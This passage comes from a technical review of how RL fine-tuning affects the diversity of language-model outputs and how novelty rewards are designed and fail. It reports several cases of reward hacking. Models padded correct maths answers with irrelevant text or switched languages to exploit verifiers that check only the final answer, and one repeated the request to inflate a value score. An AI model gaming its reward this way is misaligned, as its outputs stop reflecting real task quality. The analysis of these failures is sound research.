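Here, $\phi$ is the pressure an algorithm puts on an answer, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of an entropy bonus, which pulls the two probabilities together. The diversity decay theorem describes what happens under three algorithms when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The theorem predicts that one correct answer will come to dominate, because the difference in pressure between two correct answers is $(p_a - p_b)/\rho$, where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are their probabilities and $\rho$ is the total probability of all correct answers. For the two proofs, this is 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82 in favor of the common one. The difference grows as the common proof becomes more likely, until the policy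 produces almost nothing else.

Under GRPO, all correct answers get the same reward, so training reinforces them equally. The ratio between the two proofs should stay at 10, but nothing restores it after a chance disturbance. A group of eight has a 61% chance of not containing the rare proof. Over many updates the ratio drifts at random, like the frequency of a gene in a small population, until one answer or a small subset dominates.

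Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For DPO, the theorem predicts equalization, meaning that the probabilities of the correct answers move toward one another. This makes the wording more diverse but not necessarily the ideas, because DPO treats each text as a separate answer. If ten of eleven correct answers are rewordings of the same proof, equal probabilities still give that proof ten elevenths of the total.

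Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar checked these predictions in a simulation with twelve possible answers, eight of them correct and grouped into three strategies. STaR collapsed almost immediately. DPO evened out the strategies early on. GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps to settle on one dominant answer with 16 samples per batch, and had not settled after 5,000 steps with 64. Larger batches therefore slow the drift but require more computation.

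The theorem covers these three algorithms when there is little or no reward for diversity, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar say that it does not cover every objective based on a single score. In their equations for GRPO, sampling noise keeps moving probability among correct answers after the wrong ones have gone. The equations leave out the fact that GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all correct, so the drift should slow as a model masters a problem.

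GRPO may not be neutral even before that point. The theorem assumes that each update raises the log-probability of every correct answer by the same amount. Suppose instead that the policy stores a separate score for each answer, and that each correct sample raises the score of the answer it contains. The common proof is sampled ten times as often, so its score rises ten times as much. As long as the groups still contain some mistakes, the ratio will grow beyond 10 even without noise. A real language model shares parameters across answers and fits neither assumption exactly.

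GRPO can preserve more variety than a method that compares answers with one another. In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher by rescoring its attempts after seeing a correct answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) proves that the best policy under this method can widen the gap in probability between equally correct answers. The correct answer shown to the teacher is usually a common one, and the teacher gives higher probability to attempts that resemble it.

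One experiment used 100 possible actions, with two separate regions that earned the same reward. GRPO with a KL penalty found both regions, while self-distillation collapsed to one of them at every penalty strength. So a correctness reward doesn't always lead to a single answer, at least in a problem this small.

### Poems full of light

Experiments on real language models also show concentration, though few isolate its cause. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on competition problems. The model's average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident. The higher confidence is only indirect evidence of lost diversity, because a competition problem normally has one right final answer and a better model should be more confident in it.

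Poetry gives a more direct view because there is no single right poem. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected about 1.13 million English poems from 16 open models. The prompts combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects. Several models wrote the prompts so that no one prompt style would dominate the results.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to certain model families. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

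The models could produce many more words and rhymes than these habits suggest. Even the model with the fewest produced 9,817 different rhyming pairs. But the most frequent 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes in a model's poems, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. For ordinary words, the figures were 46% to 61% for the models and 25% for the human poems.

The real gap between models and people is probably smaller than the measured one. The human collection had only 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. As a collection grows, it gains rare words faster than common ones, so the top 1% of its vocabulary tends to cover a larger share of the text. The human poems were also published work by many poets, and a single poet would probably repeat more.

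Matthews and Hamilton tested only fully trained models, so their results can't separate the repetition caused by reward training from the repetition already present before it. Robert Kirk and colleagues compared the training stages in 2024. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, that comparison found that diversity survived the stage in which a model imitates example answers but dropped notably after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because that feedback rewards human preferences and not correctness alone, the finding supports the general mechanism more than the specific claim about verifiers.

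### More distinct answers because more of them work

Diversity can fall across all outputs while rising among the useful ones. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that researchers should count only the differences between outputs good enough to use. They tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families at different stages of training, including versions trained with DPO and with reinforcement learning.

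The code evaluation used 108 open-ended tasks that specified a program's input format but not what the program should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed. The story evaluation used 100 writing prompts and a judge that rated quality and similarity.

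On this measure, models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning were more diverse than both the base models and those that had only imitated examples. The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation was about 2.5 standard deviations for code and 2.8 for stories. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, however, the models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning wrote more repetitive programs than the other models.

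Both findings can be true. Suppose that out of 32 programs, one model writes 4 that work, all different, while another writes 24 that work, only 12 of them different. The second model repeats itself more, but it produces three times as many distinct working programs. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would also produce more distinct correct answers when all correct answers earn the same reward, because it moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

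The size of the gain depends on how one combines validity and difference. The score for two stories is their quality ratings multiplied together, then multiplied by one minus their similarity. Two stories each rated 0.9 for quality, with a similarity of 0.6, therefore score 0.32, while two stories each rated 0.5, with a similarity of 0.3, score 0.18. When Shypula and colleagues left quality out of the score, the stories from models trained with reinforcement learning were much more alike than those from models trained only by imitation.

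The paper's pairwise formula for code treats a working program and a broken one as different. A set of 16 copies of one working program and 16 failures would score about 0.52 out of 1, even though it contains only one usable idea. This makes it harder to compare models that fail at different rates. The paper's other proposed measure, the number of distinct working programs, avoids the problem.

Validity was also a weak requirement in these tests, since a program only had to run. A user who wants any working program may well be better off with the trained model. The greater repetition among its valid answers matters more for a hard problem that only an unusual approach can solve.

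### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether training on correctness teaches a model anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues raised the question in the 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, Yue and colleagues hold that training mostly reweights solutions the model could already produce. Dymetman cites the same paper among those in which the trained model's pass@k at large values of $k$ sometimes falls below the base model's.

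The best policy for a 0-or-1 reward raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it can't lower pass@k on the training problems. If pass@k does fall there, training has missed that policy because of drift, a limit on what the model can represent, or a poor optimization path. On new problems, pass@k may also fall because a habit that worked in training displaces a rare approach that would have succeeded.

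Whether training adds an ability is better judged by how much it changes the probability of a solution than by whether the solution was possible before. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 tries, which gives it a pass@256 of about 0.3%. If training raised its success rate to one half, most people would call that a new ability, even though the model could already have produced the solution. The formula for the best policy seems to support Yue and colleagues, because it only multiplies probabilities that the reference model already assigns. But a language model gives almost every string some probability, so by that standard no training could add an ability.

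If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, only about one in 12,500 groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer. In every other group, all the rewards are zero, which makes all the advantages zero, so the model learns nothing. It is therefore much easier for training on correctness to reinforce solutions the model sometimes produces than to find ones it almost never produces.

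One response is a curriculum that moves from easier problems to harder ones. Success on the easier problems may raise a model's chances on the harder ones until its groups begin to contain correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title.

Other researchers attribute the fall in pass@k to the form of the KL penalty. Dymetman reports a 2025 finding by Long Li and colleagues that replacing the usual penalty with a forward KL or a related divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k. If so, the fall is partly due to design choices rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

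Nicolicioiu and colleagues offer some evidence from a task where they could identify each strategy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which some routes to the target were short and others long. They then tested it on harder graphs with some routes removed, so a model that had learned only the easy routes would fail. Self-distillation completely failed this test, although it did well on ordinary graphs. GRPO's pass@k kept rising with more samples on the ordinary graphs, but GRPO explored relatively few kinds of route until they added a diversity reward.

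These results are compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues say. The training they studied may mostly sharpen existing skills, while other choices of problems, penalties and rewards preserve or extend the range of solutions. Pass@1 alone can't distinguish sharper skills from new ones, because both raise it.

### Restoring variety before training begins

If GRPO can learn only from answers that appear in its groups, a more varied starting model should give it more to learn from. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) tested this by restoring some variety to the model before reinforcement learning and leaving the correctness reward unchanged.

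Sahu and colleagues start with two versions of a model, a base version that has only learned to predict text and a version trained to follow instructions. The two write answers together, with the base version supplying words where many continuations are plausible and the instruction-following version supplying punctuation and the more predictable words. Special markers show where the base version took over. The team created 12,000 such answers to 4,000 writing prompts, then trained the instruction-following model on them. The resulting model inserts the markers itself and works without the base version.

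In a human evaluation with Llama 3.1 8B, annotators judged sets of stories from the new model more creative than those from the original in 70.3% of comparisons. The annotators disagreed about quality, so Sahu and colleagues relied on automatic scores to measure it.

They then trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, one starting from the original model and one from the more varied model. Both used groups of eight, 1,000 training steps and the same problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the share of problems solved on MATH and AMC, another such set, averaged over three runs.

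| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | AMC before | AMC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| More varied | 42.4% | 45.9% | 42.8% | 47.8% |

The more varied model finished ahead on both tests, but only the AMC result suggests that variety helped reinforcement learning itself. On MATH, GRPO added 3.5 points to each model, so the varied model's final 5-point lead predated GRPO. On AMC, the varied model started slightly behind and gained 5 points, while the original gained only 0.6.

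Variety may not be the reason for that larger gain. The experiment has no third model trained on the same 12,000 answers without the markers, so the extra training data could have helped in some other way. Qwen3-8B's results on variety were also mixed. Its stories became more diverse in plot and on some measures of meaning, but their score on one common measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.399 to 0.369. Sahu and colleagues measured variety in stories and accuracy in mathematics, so it is unclear whether the model tried more kinds of solution during training.

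## What happens when novelty is overweighted

Rewarding novelty itself is a more direct way to prevent repetition than varying the starting model. It can fail because the novelty measure rewards differences that nobody wants, because novelty is weighted so heavily that it outweighs a loss of quality, or because the check for correctness or quality doesn't cover the part of the output that has gone wrong. Each cause needs a different fix. Lowering the weight on a bad measure, for example, may only make the same failure less frequent.

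### Finding the exit by ignoring it

The most extreme weighting gives novelty the entire reward. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this in evolutionary computation, a family of methods that keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copy the best-scoring ones with small random changes. The score usually measures progress toward a goal. In novelty search, it measures only how far a candidate's behavior $b$ is from the most similar behaviors seen so far:

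$$\rho(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(b, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviors that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviors it has already explored.

The candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behavior as its final position. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a conventional score that rewarded stopping close to the goal. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends near the goal, and the correct route first led away from it.

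Selecting robots by the conventional score solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, no better than selecting them at random, which solved it in 4 of 40. Novelty search solved it in 39. On the easier maze, both methods succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the conventional score.

Novelty search did better because a robot that stops in a familiar dead end gets almost no reward, however close it is to the goal. Novelty search also rewards what Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, behaviors that look like failures but lead to a solution. A verifier can't do this for a language model, because it gives a failed proof with a promising new idea the same zero as any other failed proof.

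However, Lehman and Stanley checked every robot against the goal and stopped the search when one reached it, so novelty search needed only one success in tens of thousands of trials. A policy has to give good answers regularly. If novelty were its only reward, training would push it away from a correct answer as soon as that answer became familiar.

### When the walls come down

Novelty search also depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could wander into unlimited empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search using the conventional score solved it in 2. A robot could now be rewarded for novelty by stopping at a new spot outside the maze, without getting any better at navigating mazes.

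A large space of possible behaviors was not enough to cause this failure. In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley kept the walls but recorded 200 positions along each robot's path, describing its behavior with 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search did about as well as before. They attribute this partly to their algorithm, which starts with small networks and adds complexity gradually, so it finds simple behaviors before chaotic ones.

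Irrelevant novelty was easy to produce outside the walls and never ran out. Novelty made up the whole reward in both versions of the maze, so its weight can't explain why their results differed. The problem was the novelty measure, which treated every stopping place as equally interesting.

A measure can also miss useful novelty. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze looked identical, and novelty search solved the enclosed maze in 11 of 40 runs.

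Text resembles the maze without walls. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible strings of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are meaningless.

In 2010, the same two researchers proposed minimal criteria novelty search, a variant in which a candidate must also meet a basic standard. In the open maze, for example, the robot could be required to stop somewhere inside it. In two maze experiments, the variant found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or search guided by a conventional score. Some early candidates must be able to meet the standard, or the search has no candidates to build on. Some rewards for language models similarly count novelty only when an answer passes a test of correctness or quality.

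### The noisy TV

Research on curiosity in reinforcement learning ran into a similar problem. A curious agent learns to predict what it will observe next and earns a reward when its prediction is wrong. Errors should occur where the agent still has something to learn, so the reward should fade as it learns. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents trained this way learned to play many Atari games without any reward from the games themselves.

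Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors fails when some of those errors never go away. If a television in the agent's environment shows random pictures, the agent can't predict the next picture however long it watches, so it keeps earning rewards for watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Schmidhuber in 1991.

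Suppose an agent can watch either a repeating sequence of numbers or rolls of a fair die, and its reward is the surprisal of what it sees. Once it has learned the sequence, watching it earns no reward, but watching the die still earns an average of log 6, or about 1.79, per roll, even if the agent knows the exact odds. The expected reward of a perfect predictor equals the entropy of what it observes, so the agent goes wherever the outcomes are most random.

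*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as confusing two kinds of uncertainty. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (2018) added a noisy TV to a maze. The TV drastically slowed learning, although the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently when the runs were long enough. The paper also notes that the noise doesn't have to be truly random, because a predictable event can hold an agent's attention in the same way if the agent's model is too weak to predict it.

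Two remedies change how novelty is measured without changing its weight in the reward. An early one was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The error for the die stays at 1.79, so the agent gets no reward for watching it, but the number sequence still brings a reward while the agent is learning it. A later remedy was to predict only the things an agent can affect, but this failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control for the television.

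More recently, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that earned a bonus for unfamiliar states with one that learned to reach a single goal without such a bonus. In a grid with one noisy room, the agent with the bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as the other agent, even after it had found the goal. It also visited 91% of the possible states, versus 36% for the other agent, so counting visited states alone would make it look like the better explorer. The noise reduced its success rate only modestly, by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

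A reward for surprising text has the same weakness. If we pick every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the average surprisal under any language model is at least log 50,000, or 10.8 nats per token. Sensible writing is much more predictable, so a reward for surprisal alone favors gibberish.

### Guessing the request from the answer

Franceschelli and Musolesi try to prevent this with a score called CoVO, short for Context-based Value and Originality. With $x$ for the request, $y$ for the answer and $p$ for the reference model's probabilities, the score is

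$$s(x,y) = \lambda_v \log p(x\mid y) - \lambda_o \log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term stands for value. To calculate it, Franceschelli and Musolesi show the reference model the answer, ask which instruction led to it, and look up the probability of the real instruction. The term is high when the request is easy to infer from the answer, as it should be for a good sonnet about the sea. The second term, the answer's surprisal, stands for originality. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_o$ were both 1 in every experiment. The score needs no verifier, reward model or human ratings.

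The value term offers less protection than it seems to. Bayes' rule says that

$$\log p(x\mid y) - \log p(y\mid x) = \log p(x) - \log p(y)$$

For any one request, $\log p(x)$ is constant. With equal weights and consistent probabilities, the score therefore ranks answers only by how improbable they are as texts, regardless of the request. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that equal weights amount to maximizing $-\log p(y)$.

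In practice, each term is averaged over its own tokens, which gives the request some influence again. If a request has 10 tokens and a poem has 100, a given change in log-probability counts ten times as much in the value term as in the originality term.

The originality score also compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token at that point, so a poem made up entirely of the most likely tokens scores zero. Without this adjustment, the average originality of Llama's poems was 1.65 instead of 0.80, while the value term changed proportionally much less. Models trained on the unadjusted score tended to write more repetitive and ungrammatical poems. The two versions of the score ranked answers in nearly the same order, which suggests that the main problem was the weight on originality.

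### Fewer copied poems and fewer limericks

For the poetry experiment, Franceschelli and Musolesi trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, on requests that each paired one of five tones with one of five forms, such as a dark haiku or a happy sonnet. They compared the models' poems with about 84,000 public-domain poems to find copied passages. The table gives results for the requests used in training. The scores for meter and tone run from 0 to 1, and the meter score covers only forms with metrical rules.

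| Model | Longest copied passage, in tokens | Line-level meter | Requested tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 149 | 0.360 | 0.634 |
| Llama, CoVO | 8 | 0.080 | 0.662 |
| Llama, CoVO and KL penalty | 16 | 0.300 | 0.661 |
| Qwen, original | 8 | 0.520 | 0.817 |
| Qwen, CoVO | 7 | 0.440 | 0.744 |
| Qwen, CoVO and KL penalty | 7 | 0.440 | 0.779 |

Llama usually copied less than the fall from 149 tokens to 8 suggests. The 149-token match came from a single poem, in which the original model, asked for a happy sonnet, reproduced almost all of Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow". The longest match in an average poem fell from 9.6 tokens to 4.7. Qwen had little to gain because it had hardly copied anything to begin with, and it became worse at both meter and tone.

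Llama lost meter partly because CoVO measures value by how well the reference model can guess the request from the poem. This is a poor test of whether a poem follows the rules of its form, because a reader can often recognize an attempted limerick from its playful tone even if the lines have the wrong shape. After training without a KL penalty, Llama's limericks kept that tone, but only one in 25 had a traditional opening, "There was an old dog".

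Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that a model can exploit either the originality term or the value term of the score. It can raise originality by writing unpredictable nonsense. One response to a request for a nostalgic couplet had three lines and began "A spondaic ha ha / to be sibilant of our first love". It was among the most original poems by CoVO's measure. A model can also raise the value term by repeating the request. Llama once wrote only "a poem" and received one of the highest scores. The originality term doesn't reliably prevent this, because an answer that repeats the request may itself be unusual.

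The KL penalty, which directly opposes the originality term, made these failures much less common and restored most of the meter Llama had lost. It didn't correct the measure of value, and the few repetitive poems that remained still scored highest on it.

### Different wording, same mathematics

In mathematics, Franceschelli and Musolesi could add a verifier's reward for correct answers to CoVO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH. Accuracy hardly changed. On MATH, the original model solved 33.55% of the problems, compared with 33.29% after training on CoVO alone and 33.76% after training on CoVO with the correctness reward. The best result was a gain of about ten problems out of 4,546.

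The KL penalty did not help here, since CoVO with the penalty scored 32.79%. The solutions used a wider range of word sequences, but a measure of their difference in meaning stayed at 0.803. Franceschelli and Musolesi found that the model usually moved to closely related solutions and changed only some of the steps. In this case, CoVO did little damage and produced little mathematical novelty.

### Seven different answers, four countries

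On *NoveltyBench*, Llama 3.2 3B gave 8.71 distinct answers in ten after training with CoVO and no KL penalty, up from 4.31. Its utility score, which Franceschelli and Musolesi label quality, barely changed, from 3.90 to 3.89, so the gain in novelty apparently did not reduce quality.

Utility counts only distinct answers, so a model that gives twice as many for the same utility must be giving worse ones on average. Under the benchmark's usual discount for later answers, the average rating of a distinct answer must have been at least 5.6 out of 10 before training and no more than about 5.0 afterward. The version with a KL penalty more plausibly improved both the number and the quality of answers, with 7.13 distinct answers and a utility of 4.88.

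Part of the gain in novelty was also a measurement error. When asked ten times to name a Spanish-speaking country, the original model named Mexico, Colombia and Spain, and the benchmark's classifier gave it a distinctness score of 3. The model trained with CoVO added only Chile, but its score rose to 7 because it phrased its answers in more ways. The model trained with CoVO and the penalty named only Mexico and Colombia, yet it scored 5 for distinctness, and its utility was higher than the original model's, at 7.06 against 5.98.

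Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that CoVO mostly changed the form of the answers, although some prompts produced new content. CoVO's originality term is partly responsible, because it counts an unusual sentence about Mexico as original. Its value term is also sensitive to wording. When Franceschelli and Musolesi rephrased the question used to guess the request, Qwen2.5 7B finished training with 6.03 distinct answers instead of 4.52, and a utility of 4.50 instead of 3.91.

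### The right answer, followed by noise

A verifier keeps wrong answers from earning the correctness reward, but many verifiers for mathematics check only the final answer, so they miss nonsense elsewhere in the response. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a small model on GSM8K with a correctness reward and DQO, a method that adds a reward for groups of answers that differ in meaning. The model learned to solve the problem and then write something irrelevant.

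In one example, the model correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins and then started on an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five. The extra text made its answer less like the others in the group without risking the correctness reward.

Chen and colleagues first tried to fix this by giving less credit for diversity to responses that had little similarity to the prompt. The fix failed because the model added noise that resembled the prompt. For example, after correctly calculating the length of a man's lunches and breaks, it made up a second problem about how long he had to walk his dog.

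The behavior stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the verifier with a reward model that read the whole response. The verifier was therefore a main cause, because it had ignored text that the diversity measure counted. They conclude that rewards based only on the final answer are inherently open to this kind of hacking, but that goes further than their evidence. Deleting everything after the final answer before measuring diversity would close the loophole they found, although a model might then put its irrelevant text before the answer.

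Chen and colleagues also varied the weight on diversity while keeping the reward model and the type of diversity measure the same. DQO has a setting that limits the penalty for near-identical answers. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 makes the gap in reward between a pair of identical answers and a pair of unrelated ones about six times as large. On a set of general instructions, this change raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. With the overall weight on diversity halved, the same change lowered quality only from 6.47 to 6.04, so the collapse came from the weight.

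On GSM8K, a moderately stronger push for diversity, with the setting lowered to 0.5, slightly improved both pass@1 and pass@10. Lowering it to 0.1 reduced pass@1 from 76.3% to 73.3% but raised pass@10 from 91.2% to 93.9%, a trade-off that might suit someone who can check ten answers. With twice the overall weight on diversity, however, lowering the setting to 0.1 cut pass@1 from 76.7% to 63.5% and also reduced pass@10.

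### A bonus for unusual phrases

Li and colleagues found a similar hack with a simpler measure of diversity. Their bonus was the share of an answer's four-word sequences (4-grams) that appeared in no other answer in its group. They multiplied this share by the correctness reward, so a wrong answer received no reward, however unusual it was.

A model can raise this share without changing how it solves the problem. Suppose a correct solution has 100 four-word sequences, of which 10 are unique. If the model then adds rambling that contains another 200 sequences, all unique, the share rises from 10% to 70%. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to do this in competition mathematics. After giving its final answer, it wrote about which parts had been difficult and what it had learned. It also switched to other languages, which makes nearly every phrase unique.

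Averaged over four competition benchmarks, the model trained with this bonus had a pass@1 of 22.49%, slightly below the 23.40% for plain GRPO, though it did better on one of the four. When a classifier measured diversity by judging whether two solutions used different strategies, pass@1 rose to 26.91%. The verifier and the multiplication were the same in both cases, so the increase from 22.49% comes from the change in how diversity was measured.

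The checker still made the rambling possible. In Li and colleagues' writing experiments, a reward model scored the whole answer, and the 4-gram bonus did not lower quality. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 53.8% of the time, against 52.6% for a comparable version of GRPO. The number of distinct answers on *NoveltyBench* rose from 2.28 to 3.59, although the classifier-based reward reached 5.49. The writing runs also had a small KL penalty, while the mathematics runs had none, so nothing in the mathematics reward penalized a sudden change of language.

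## How novelty is turned into a number

Designing a novelty score requires choosing what to compare an answer with and which features to compare. Li and colleagues used two diversity bonuses on the same mathematics problems, and only one improved accuracy.

Which solutions count as different depends on the features a novelty score compares. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model might solve $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. The first applies the quadratic formula and writes out every step. The second applies the same formula but goes straight to $(5 \pm 1)/2$. The third factors the equation into $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$. A score based on wording can treat all three as different, while a score based on method groups the first two together.

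A novelty score depends just as much on what an answer is compared with. Suppose a model that nearly always used the quadratic formula learns to factor every equation of this kind. Its factored solutions are highly novel compared with the answers of a frozen copy of the original model, but not compared with the other answers in their group, which also use factoring. Factoring is novel at first compared with the model's own past answers, then becomes familiar, and it was never novel compared with published work.

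Comparing word sequences takes the least compute of these methods. It works well for finding copied passages, and Franceschelli and Musolesi used it this way to check poems against a large collection. As a reward, it also encourages paraphrasing, and it led to rambling in Li and colleagues' mathematics runs.

### Favoring the less likely proof

Designers can also use the model's own probabilities to score novelty, treating improbable answers as novel, which is another method that takes little compute. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that scoring novelty token by token counts surprising words as meaningful exploration. The survey also found no study that compares the main novelty rewards on a shared benchmark.

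Formal proofs are well suited to testing rewards for improbable answers, because a proof checker rejects incoherent ones. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, with 32 attempts at each theorem. To see how ordinary GRPO affected unusual correct proofs, they first ranked the attempts at 800 training problems by their probability under the original model, then checked which correct proofs had become more likely after training. The most probable correct proofs had often become more likely, but the least probable almost never had.

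Real training may therefore favor common answers more than Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theorem predicts. GRPO's objective doesn't require this extra bias, and He et al. suspect it comes from the optimizer, which turns the objective into changes to the model's parameters.

Neglecting rare proofs matters most when someone samples many attempts. Suppose a model proves a theorem in one of every 512 attempts on average, and training makes each attempt 20% more likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 barely changes.

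The unlikeliness reward is meant to correct the neglect:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta_{\mathrm{rank}}\,\frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. Ranks run from 0 for the most probable attempt under the current policy to $G-1$ for the least probable. With $\beta_{\mathrm{rank}}$ at 0.25 and 32 attempts, the reward for a valid proof is 0.75 if it was the most probable attempt and about 0.99 if it was the least probable.

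During one run through 9,600 theorems, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the unlikeliness reward solved 8,065. That version also had a KL penalty five times as strong and updated the model twice on each batch instead of once. Training with both changes but no unlikeliness reward solved 8,008, so the reward accounts for only 57 of the 205 theorems gained over ordinary GRPO in this comparison.

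The unlikeliness reward may be more useful as a substitute for the second update per batch, which slows training. With one update per batch and the stronger penalty, the model trained with this reward solved 8,023 theorems. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped pass@k from falling at large $k$ but hardly improved on the original model.

Ranking by probability does not account for what a proof does. A long proof usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so padding a valid proof with harmless steps can raise its reward. Odd variable names can also raise it. Ranks also do not reflect how much proofs differ in probability, so two proofs with almost equal probabilities can be as far apart in rank as a common proof and a very rare one.

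### Surprise under a frozen model

Under the unlikeliness reward, a proof loses its advantage once it becomes the usual one. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, consider this a weakness. They argue that a target based on the current policy drifts toward whatever the model already does well, which weakens the push for diversity as training continues. They therefore measure surprise under a reference model saved before reinforcement learning. An answer's score is the average surprisal of its 100 most surprising tokens:

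$$s(y) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t \,\in\, \mathrm{top}\,100} -\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They then compare the correct answers to each prompt by subtracting their average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. They limit the resulting z-score to between −2 and 2 and add one tenth of it to the reward, so a correct answer gains or loses at most 0.2. Wrong answers get no bonus.

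Surprisal is averaged over only the 100 most surprising tokens because the answers are very long. At about 25,000 tokens, most of an answer is formatting and routine steps, so the average surprisal of the whole text hardly differs from one answer to the next. On the puzzles used for training, the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt was 0.024 for the whole text and 0.276 for the top 100 tokens. The z-score used by Maniparambil and colleagues divides by this spread, so the bonus is about the same size either way, contrary to their calculation that the smaller spread would have made it negligible. A better reason for the restriction is that the most surprising tokens are more likely to mark real decisions, such as abandoning an approach.

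A drawback of freezing the reference is that the score can keep penalizing a proof after it has become rare. Suppose the policy moves from a common proof to one that the reference model rarely gave, until seven of eight correct answers use the new proof. The frozen score still ranks the old proof as the least novel, so the one answer that uses it loses 0.2 and the other seven gain about 0.04 each. The unlikeliness reward would by now give the old proof the higher reward. Maniparambil and colleagues left a full comparison with such rewards to future work, so their case for freezing remains untested.

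In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning on logic puzzles alone and tested on 100 hard mathematics problems. Its pass@32 was 23% before this training, 29% after training without the novelty bonus, and 36% after training with it. Pass@1 was only 2.8% without the bonus and 3.2% with it.

The seven-point gain at pass@32 is weak evidence. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other missed, but missed 9 that the other solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The team also chose the training step at which the bonus model's mathematics score peaked. At that step, its accuracy on one kind of training puzzle was 46%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training, although it did better on two of the other three kinds.

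The bonus had a clearer effect on how the model worked. Ordinary training cut backtracking on the hard mathematics problems from 0.41 to 0.08 times per answer, and the bonus brought it back to 0.41. In one problem, the model guessed that three variables were equal at the minimum, found that this was impossible, and switched to a method that gave the right answer. But on the 16 problems that only the model trained with the bonus solved, just 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained the patterns of guessing and backtracking that Maniparambil and colleagues looked for. Backtracking therefore probably explains only part of the gain.

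### Distance from earlier answers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, keep the embeddings of the six most recent correct answers to each prompt. They compare a new correct answer with these and with the other correct answers in its group. If $z$ is the new answer's embedding and $M$ is the set of embeddings to compare it with, its novelty is

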